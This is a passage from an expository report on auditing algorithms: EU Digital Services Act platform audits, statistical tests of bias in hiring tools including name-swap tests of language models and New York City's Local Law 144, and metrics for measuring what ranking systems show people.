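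The counts are uncertain. KPMG's later chart shows 84% of first-round opinions as negative, which would be 16 services rather than 18. For individual obligations, Zornetta's table of the same reports adds up to about 3% negative, compared with KPMG's 11%. Most of the first reports lacked a summary table, so each reader had to decide what to count.

The auditors found faults. Deloitte concluded that Booking.com met 33 of its 80 applicable requirements and failed 17, but could not reach a conclusion on the other 30. About a third of the services fell short on the basic report on content moderation that the Act requires. In the second round, services most often failed Article 16(5), which requires them to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on it, up from 15%.

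KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, describes the overall trend as steady improvement. Companies probably did improve on duties that an auditor can check against records. For example, the share of negative conclusions on Article 16(6), which covers how services process reports of illegal content, fell from 36% to 14%.

But their internal controls remained weak. No auditor could rely solely on a service's controls over its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees. At the clothing retailer Zalando, the auditor never found the controls sufficient for any obligation. A financial-style audit depends on reliable controls. Without them, the auditor has to work from samples, which provide weaker evidence about a system that makes millions of decisions.

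### Systemic risk and the missing opinions

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require each large service to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks it creates, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate, public health and children. The service must then take effective measures against those risks. An auditor could check only whether the company carried out an assessment, or also judge whether the assessment was right.

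Albert reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found that most auditors checked only the company's procedures. They checked that it had a documented process, had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had paperwork that matched the Act. The Act requires an extra assessment before a company launches a feature that could critically affect these risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer internal rules on when to carry one out, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one.

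Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* makes a similar criticism of EY's work on YouTube. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score each risk, but its report does not make clear whether EY questioned them.

FTI's audit of X was the only one in the first round with negative conclusions on these articles. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affect systemic risks. It also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and leaving them up can also create risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit.

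In the second round, auditors gave 30% of services a positive conclusion on the duty to reduce risks, 43% a positive conclusion with comments, and 9% a negative conclusion. They withheld their conclusion on 17%.

Auditors withheld most of these conclusions because the Commission was already investigating. In its first audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on fourteen provisions, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risk, protecting minors, and parts of the system for reporting illegal content. EY explained that the investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence" that it had not seen. KPMG likewise gave no conclusion on six provisions for TikTok. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

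Albert suspects that the auditors also fear liability, since the Commission might later contradict an opinion they had signed. This fear is reasonable, because FTI did give an opinion and found X compliant on giving researchers access to public data, while the Commission had issued preliminary charges against X for non-compliance on the same point.

Still, Holznagel's objections to the practice are stronger. Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work. An auditor can report what its own tests showed and add that an investigation is open, whatever evidence the Commission holds. When auditors stay silent, the public gets no second opinion where it has most reason to want one. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reported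 the Commission's preliminary finding in July 2026 that Facebook and Instagram broke the Act with addictive features such as infinite scrolling. In December, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported a further demand on Meta. EY's first audit of Facebook had offered no conclusion on systemic risk or on several of the rules for reporting illegal content.

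### How auditors checked four platforms

In a study presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026, Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. Since all four platforms had the same legal duties over the same period, the comparison shows how much the auditors' methods differed.

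| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content (Article 27(3)) | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | KPMG could not establish that the setting worked throughout the audit period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users it is reasonably certain are minors (Article 28(2)) | EY reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | EY accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to those who say they are minors | KPMG withheld its opinion on the broader duty to protect minors (Article 28(1)), leaving age detection unexamined |
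| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or political views (Article 26(3)) | EY checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | EY relied on contracts that make the controller of the data responsible | KPMG tested whether the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

EY's check on Facebook and Instagram would pass a setting that users can find but that changes nothing. Under a related duty, Facebook must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that this option did not stay switched on, and Holznagel notes that EY's report did not mention the problem.

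The results on minors have a similar weakness. When the auditor accepts stated ages, a thirteen-year-old who claims to be nineteen counts as an adult, so Meta can pass the audit while showing that child personalised ads.

Solarova and colleagues also found that an auditor's candour counted against the platform. TikTok did worse where KPMG admitted the limits of its tests, while the other platforms received positive conclusions even though their auditors faced comparable difficulties. In *DSA Audits*, the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam, reports a similar inconsistency on another duty, letting influencers label paid content. All eight platforms it compared passed, although their auditors apparently understood the duty in different ways.

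EY's report on YouTube also contains a general disclaimer about algorithms. After explaining that algorithms may not work consistently and may reproduce a programmer's biases, EY wrote that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on their design, operation and monitoring. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Zornetta counts 62 positive conclusions in the YouTube report, but readers cannot rely on any of them to judge whether YouTube's recommender system works as intended.

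The study covers only four reports, in public versions without their confidential annexes. The auditors may have done more than they wrote down.

As a remedy, Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with artificial accounts (sock-puppet audits). To check for profiling of minors, researchers would create one group of accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and another for those aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests. The accounts would watch videos for up to an hour a day for twenty days, and the researchers would count the ads that matched each account's interests. If the platform did not show the minors' accounts significantly fewer of these ads than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that it was profiling minors.

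These tests would record what a platform does over several weeks, which a review of documents cannot. But the proposed rule for interpreting the results is unreliable. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so a platform could fail only because the researchers ran too few accounts. And if the accounts state their ages truthfully, the test does not cover children who lie about theirs. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that scripted accounts do not behave like real people and that such audits have proved hard to replicate. They would keep the existing audits for matters that scripted accounts cannot test, such as security and governance.

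### Who decides what compliance means

Auditors reply that the law gives them too little to measure against. Accounting standards define what a company may count as revenue, but the DSA does not define terms such as "easy to access" and "user friendly". KPMG staff point out in Compact that platforms can interpret these terms for themselves. The Commission's audit rules also let auditors draw on the platform's own benchmarks.

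EY's agreement with Meta stated that EY would not give legal interpretations. Its report on Facebook therefore uses the text of each obligation as the audit standard, along with Meta's definition where Meta supplied one. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints without undue delay, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. The Act also requires them to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. On Facebook, "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block. In the 2025 audit report of X, the company is even responsible for determining which obligations apply to it.

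An accountancy firm has no special legal authority to say how many hours amount to undue delay, but it could still choose a benchmark and defend it. FTI used readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, and published the benchmark it applied. Holznagel accepts that auditors would then disagree with one another, as lower courts do, but thinks the disagreement would help settle what the law means. Having auditors choose the benchmark seems better than letting each company set its own.

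The Commission has begun to supply benchmarks. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users their age is not enough and services with high-risk content need age verification. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors can use them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that they will influence the third round of audits. That round also covers a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on data access for researchers.

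The third round was due in November 2026, and some reports had not appeared by 1 December. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not show whether the companies keep users safe.

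Audits of this kind will soon cover general-purpose AI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so it must be audited every year. Its auditor will have to decide whether to repeat the disclaimer about algorithms, even though the service is largely an algorithm.

From 2028, the US state of Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The law was signed in July 2026 and is the first of its kind in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois will face the same question about benchmarks. If each developer may define the terms of its own audit, an auditor could give it a clean opinion for meeting a standard as lenient as Facebook's seven violations a year.

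## Comparing how groups of people fare

Specialists in discrimination start with the people affected rather than a company's own standards. They count how many people in each group applied and how many were accepted, then compare the groups.

Auditors can compare how often a hiring tool advances each group without knowing how the tool works. Even if nobody can explain why a language model scored one nurse above another, the hospital still knows who applied and whom the tool advanced. The same comparison works for software, a recruiter, or both together. It also detects unintended harm. If a résumé parser dropped part-time jobs, an inspection of the model would miss the problem, but the share of women who advance would still fall.

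Counting is also useful because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and an auditor can compare the shares of men and women who advance without knowing who was suitable. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) accept this as a reason for using such a measure, although their company sells more elaborate audits and they want regulators to ask for more.

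### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that a tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

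That result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. If the tool had advanced 39 women, it would have failed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the ratio alone can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out.

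Some tools only score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* makes employers publish impact ratios for their hiring software. For scoring tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. But few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 20 applicants, and 15 are men and 5 are women, the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

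An audit of one tool can also miss a disparity that builds up over several steps. If women have an impact ratio of 0.85 at the résumé screen, the skills test and the interview, each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio over all three is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

Results also depend on how finely the auditor divides people. In an example in New York City's rules, the ratio for women is 0.98, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. When the auditor combines sex with race, the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. But that figure is based on 17 applicants, of whom the tool advanced seven. If it had advanced one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

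### Whether the gap could be chance

A significance test asks how easily a gap could arise if both groups had the same chance of advancing. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, with selection rates r₁ and r₂ and an overall rate r, the usual test calculates

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above about 2 or below about −2. When the groups' chances are equal, this happens about one time in twenty. The impact ratio measures only the size of the gap, so the two tests can disagree.

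| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.84 | 3.6 |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 |

The tool with 2,000 applicants passes the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap that large about once in 3,000 times. The tool with 40 applicants fails the rule, although chance would produce such a gap about a third of the time. With 200,000 applicants, even a difference of one percentage point is statistically significant, though a regulator might reasonably ignore it. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio of selection rates and the probability that chance would produce the gap.

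Ferrara argues that fixed thresholds such as 0.8 raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He instead proposes a test much like the one above for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. His method also calculates the smallest disparity that the data could reveal, so an auditor can report when a group is too small to reveal a serious one.

New York's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that Native Americans and Pacific Islanders each make up less than 2% of the city's population, so auditors can routinely omit them. Publishing their figures, even with a wide margin of error, would be more informative.

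### Equal selection, unequal errors

Equal selection rates can hide unequal error rates, just as overall accuracy can. Suppose the hospital's tool advances 110 of 500 men and 110 of 500 women, for an impact ratio of 1.0. If those it advances include 80 of the 100 suitable men but only 60 of the 100 suitable women, its false negative rates are 20% for men and 40% for women.

An auditor who knows which people were suitable can compare false negative rates, false positive rates and precision between groups. A system usually cannot equalise all three.

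The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, the recidivism score that ProPublica had criticised for falsely flagging Black defendants more often than White ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, since similar shares of the Black and White defendants it flagged went on to reoffend. In the terms used here, ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared precision. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then showed how the measures constrain each other:

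FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is precision, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

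Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a score has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Falsely flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 300 / 500 = 0.6 | 120 / 200 = 0.6 |
| False negative rate | 200 / 500 = 0.4 | 80 / 200 = 0.4 |
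| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 0.40 | 80 / 800 = 0.10 |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.10, but if the false negative rate stayed at 0.4, precision in group A would rise to 300 / 350, or 0.86. A judge would then have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or, in effect, if the score produces no false positives.

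*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of White defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended within two years. With the precision and false negative rate of the invented example, those base rates alone would produce false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. The base rates count only recorded reoffending, which depends partly on whom the police arrest.

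The company and its critic could both be right about the figures and still disagree. Defendants who would not reoffend have the most reason to care about the false positive rate, while judges who rely on the score need to know its precision. Arithmetic can't settle which measure should take priority, but an auditor can at least state and defend a choice before seeing the results. Even then, a gap between groups that developers close in testing can reappear in use, as Amsterdam found with a model for investigating welfare applications.

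### Changing only the name

A gap in selection rates does not show what caused it. Women might advance at a lower rate than men because the tool reacts to their names, because the parser omits their part-time jobs, or because a smaller share of the women who applied hold the required licence. A paired test, in which only the name changes, isolates the effect of the name.

Recent results on language models, including those in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, have often gone in the opposite direction from the one expected. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) extended the method from hiring to lending and medical triage. They wrote profiles with no demographic content and gave each one six names in turn, suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models made 7,909 decisions about these profiles, each in a separate call so that no model could compare the versions.

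A model may give the same résumé different scores on different runs, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the names from this noise. In an earlier draft, they mistakenly concluded that the disparity was substantial because the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores was about 2.4 times the gap between two repeated runs. Even if the names had no effect, the highest and lowest of six scores would usually be further apart than two scores. For normally distributed noise, the gap would be about 2.25 times as large on average, which accounts for nearly all of the supposed disparity.

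The published version reports a test in which the group labels within each set of six were shuffled 10,000 times to see how often chance alone separated the group averages as much as the real labels did. Out of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. One combination also failed the four-fifths rule. Sonnet, an Anthropic model, advanced 50% of the profiles with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77.

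These effects are small, and the study used only five names per group, so a reaction to one or two names could look like a reaction to race. Names also suggest social class, and an effect of class could be mistaken for one of race. The results are weak evidence about working agents, because each decision was a single call to a model. Some prompts told the model to stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or let it ask for more information, which it never received. The disparities did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate.

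Paired tests can give different results in different settings. Karvonen and Marks, cited by Morla and colleagues, found that instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in bare prompts but stopped working when the prompts contained realistic detail. A software firm that tests its model with short invented résumés may therefore learn little about how its product treats real ones.

To contest a rejection, an applicant needs evidence about her own case, which impact ratios and tests on invented résumés don't provide. Barach proposes running the comparison on actual decisions. The auditor takes an applicant's file, replaces the features that reveal a protected characteristic with those of the advantaged group, and scores it again. If a rejected applicant would now advance, she has something specific to challenge. In a test using census data in place of job applications, reviewing the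 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership.

That comparison favours the method, because Barach counts candidates as harmed if the same substitution changes their result. The substitution also misses indirect effects. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio but did not bring it to parity, because the qualifications the method treats as neutral were still correlated with group membership.

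### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied these measures to hiring and promotion since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, and must state how many people were left out because their group was unknown. Employers must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

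Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In Illinois, by contrast, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

New York's Local Law 144 audits also leave out age and disability, so they cannot show whether older applicants do worse. Barach notes that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court has given preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue an age-discrimination case over screening software.

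### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits because the city keeps no public register of them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all concerned race, or race and sex combined. In *Null Compliance*, an earlier study of 13 audit reports by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a full audit contains 23 ratios, three of which equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio, especially for a small group, is therefore weak evidence against a tool.

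The data behind the ratios are a more serious problem. Employers with too few past applicants may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a Python random-number function. If scores are random, about half of every group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

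Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer advances 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5, and a larger employer advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. Together they advance 470 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.98, and the first employer can publish that figure as its own audit result. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit included. They also found identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue.

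The law does not specify where or when the data must come from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino saw published audits whose mix of applicants did not resemble New York's, and they recommend using only data from the past twelve months of hiring relevant to the city. The employer or vendor also supplies the data, so it can choose data that produces favorable results.

Some auditors and vendors nonetheless drew confident conclusions. One audit that relied entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. Another auditor reported that tools had "passed" even though it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants.

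### How much the missing people matter

Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. Several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much these gaps could change the results. For a group with a known number of applicants and selections, the selection rate must lie between two limits:

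lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The lower limit applies if everyone of unknown race belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit applies if the tool advanced them all instead.

In the city's own example, the tool advanced 412 of 797 White applicants, a rate of 0.517, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, a rate of 0.436, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If race was missing for all 250, and all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170 / 640, or 0.27, if none advanced, and as high as 420 / 640, or 0.66, if all did. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The published figure of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule, but the data are also compatible with a severe disparity.

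It is very unlikely that all 250 were Black. If Black applicants made up the same share of the unknown group as of the known one, about 38 of the 250 would be Black, and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94, a range that still includes 0.8. Across the published audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Gerchick and colleagues doubt the milder assumption too, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

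Employers could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool advanced, a number they already have. Suppose it advanced 115 of the 250. In the worst case, the 135 it rejected were all Black and none of the 115 it advanced were, which gives a ratio of 0.63. In the best case, the ratio is 1.09. The law does not require employers to publish this number, and adding it to the next version of the rules would take very little effort.

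### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students, acting as job seekers, look for audits by 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notice to applicants from 13. The researchers could not establish that any particular employer was breaking the law, so the share of employers with no report found, about 95%, is not a violation rate.

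The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two hospitals could buy the same software, and only the one that gives its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Each employer decides whether it meets this test, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the score. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may believe the law does not cover its tool, or may have kept its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because the public cannot tell whether the employer is complying with the law or violating it.

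Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their impact ratios. Fines for one violation a day come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. Some employers gave up the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That protects applicants only if the recruiters who replace the software are less biased, and no law requires employers to publish the recruiters' impact ratios.

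The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency.

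The agency accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

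More inspections would help with late, missing or incomplete audits. But audits could still use pooled data or random scores, which don't show how an employer's own applicants fare, because the rules allow pooling and test data. To learn how those applicants fare, the city would have to require each employer's own results at its actual cut-off, wherever it has enough applicants to calculate them.

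### Using sensitive data in Europe

Before comparing groups, a European employer must check whether it may hold data on who belongs to each one. EU data-protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, so the employer needs a specific legal ground to compare ethnic groups. Sex and age do not have this protection, so it can compare men with women fairly easily.

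Article 4a of the AI Act now allows companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. A company must limit the reuse of the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document who sees them, and record why it needed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the conditions in full. The EU's data-protection authorities asked in January for such processing to remain "strictly necessary", as the National Law Review reports, and the final text contains that condition. EU lawmakers extended the permission to deployers because their actions can also cause bias, as when a hospital's recruiters overrule low scores more often for men.

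The rule that other data must be insufficient could cause disputes. A paired test with invented résumés needs no sensitive data, so an authority might ask why the hospital cannot run one. The hospital could reasonably answer that a test that changes only the name could not detect a parser that mishandles the work histories of one ethnic group, because both versions of the résumé would contain the same history.

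Read literally, the ban on sharing the data would stop the hospital from sending applicants' ethnic data to the software firm or an outside auditor. It would also stop employers from pooling individual records, as they do in New York. Employers could probably still share anonymous totals of applicants and selections in each group. An auditor needs only those totals to calculate an impact ratio, but would have to trust the hospital's count.

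Permission to use the data does not produce them, either. European applicants can leave the question about ethnicity blank, just as New Yorkers do.

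## Measuring what ranking systems put in front of people

Calculating an impact ratio requires a yes or no for every applicant, but search engines, video feeds and AI assistants usually rank items instead. A video ranked 400th is still on the platform, though almost nobody will see it. Platform researchers therefore record an item's position as well as whether it appears. They usually work from outside the company, without its help.

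One reason auditors observe what a ranking system does is that they distrust accounts of how it is supposed to work. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. Observing behaviour is also a better test of user controls than checking that a setting exists, as EY did for Facebook. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tests TikTok's feed controls by copying artificial accounts after an initial run, so that researchers can compare the controls on accounts with the same history. The paper adds that a change an audit can detect may still not match what users expect from a control.

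Outside observers have trouble telling which part of a system caused a result. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, built a film recommender in which nine components each propose up to 200 films, a merging rule keeps 200 of them, and a final model picks the ten that the user sees. One user was not shown *Mary Poppins*. Seven components had proposed it, but the final model ranked it 15th. Switching off one of the two components that had not proposed the film made no difference. But with three other components also off, switching off that same component moved the film up to sixth place, because the component had been supporting competing films. Someone who sees only the final ten can tell that *Mary Poppins* is missing, but would need to run the system's parts to find out why.

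### What a place in the ranking is worth

Suppose the hospital's tool ranks six nurses and puts three men above three women. Each group has half the places, but recruiters read from the top and may stop early. Researchers therefore give each place a weight that stands for the attention it can expect. A common choice is

weight = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

| Rank | Applicant | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 1.000 |
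| 2 | Man | 0.631 |
| 3 | Man | 0.500 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.431 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.387 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.356 |

A group's exposure is the sum of its members' weights. The men have 2.131 of the total 3.305, so they get about 64% of the exposure with half the places. Alternating men and women, with a man first, would still give the men 57%. No fixed order of these six gives the groups equal exposure. The closest puts one group in places 1, 5 and 6, which gives it 53%. To get closer to equal, the tool would have to vary the order from one recruiter to the next.

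The weights are a convention, and they affect the result. With a weight of 1 / rank, which falls faster, the men's share would be 75%. An auditor should therefore state the weights and, where possible, check them against how far down the list recruiters read. A company that knows the formula in advance could also tune its ranking to score well on it.

Exposure measures how attention is likely to be divided, but not whether the better applicants get more of it. To check that, researchers use normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which measures the quality of a ranking. The auditor multiplies each item's relevance score by the weight of its position in the ranking, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the total that the best possible order would give.

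nDCG = Σ (relevance × weight) / the same sum for the ideal order

If only three of the six nurses are suitable and they hold the top three places, nDCG is 1. If they hold the bottom three, it is 1.174 / 2.131, or 0.55. But if all six are equally suitable, every order scores 1, including the one that puts all the women last. A high nDCG therefore shows that a ranking serves the person searching, but the nurses can still get very unequal exposure. Somebody also has to decide what is relevant, and a platform that counts every click as relevant could give a perfect score to a feed full of posts that people regret opening.

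### Comparing lists and feeds

Researchers compare two users' ranked lists to find out whether they see different things. The Jaccard distance is the share of items across the two lists that appear in only one of them. If two top-ten lists have nine comments in common, two of the eleven distinct comments appear in only one list, so the distance is 2/11, or 0.18. This measure ignores order. The normalised Damerau–Levenshtein distance is the fewest insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighbours needed to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the list. Two lists of the same ten comments with the first two swapped have a Jaccard distance of 0 and an edit distance of 0.1. Swapping the last two would also give 0.1, although fewer people would notice it. Neither measure shows whether one user's list is worse than the other's.

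Amplification compares an algorithmic feed with a baseline. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this formula for a set of posts:

amplification = (share of users reached with the algorithm / share reached without it − 1) × 100%

If a party's posts reach 12% of users with ranked feeds and 8% of users with chronological feeds, their amplification is 50%. A negative figure means ranking reduces the share of users the posts reach.

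Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, apply the same formula to the contents of a feed, comparing the share of, for example, political posts in the algorithmic For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) with the share in its chronological Following feed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* uses the posts published by a user's contacts as the baseline. If the contacts publish 1,000 posts and the user sees 100 of them, a group that published 50 of the 1,000 should account for about five of the posts seen. If it accounts for ten, its amplification is 100%.

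A chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it favours accounts that post often and shows only posts from accounts the user follows, whereas For You includes others. Morosini and colleagues accept that their ratio measures the whole change from one feed to the other, not the effect of ranking alone. Ratios can also make small changes in rare content look large. A rise in toxic posts from 0.2% to 0.4% of a feed is an amplification of 100%, but it adds only two posts in every thousand. Morosini and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other in some analyses, which also avoids dividing by zero on the many days when an account sees no toxic posts in its chronological feed.

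The rate of harmful exposure is the share of the posts a person sees that meet some definition of harm, so it depends on what counts as seen and what counts as harmful. Twitter's researchers counted a post as seen when half of it had been visible for half a second. Morosini and colleagues count any post that loads while the account is browsing, and they identify harmful posts with software that scores toxicity, using a cut-off of 0.5.

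Mistakes by such software can make real differences look smaller. Suppose that 1% of the posts in a chronological feed and 2% of those in an algorithmic feed are toxic. If the software catches 80% of the toxic posts but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will report rates of about 1.8% and 2.6%, so a true amplification of 100% will look like 44%. Even an accurate rate measures only what people saw. Experiments on the people themselves are needed to find out whether it changed their opinions.

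### How researchers collect the evidence

The sock-puppet audit that Solarova and colleagues proposed for ads shown to minors would compare accounts of different ages. To compare political leanings, researchers give each account a history by having it search for or watch chosen content. They then check that the platform has responded to that history and record what it shows each account. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its accounts on machines inside the country, with the language set to Kyrgyz. It used each account only once, so that one test could not influence the next.

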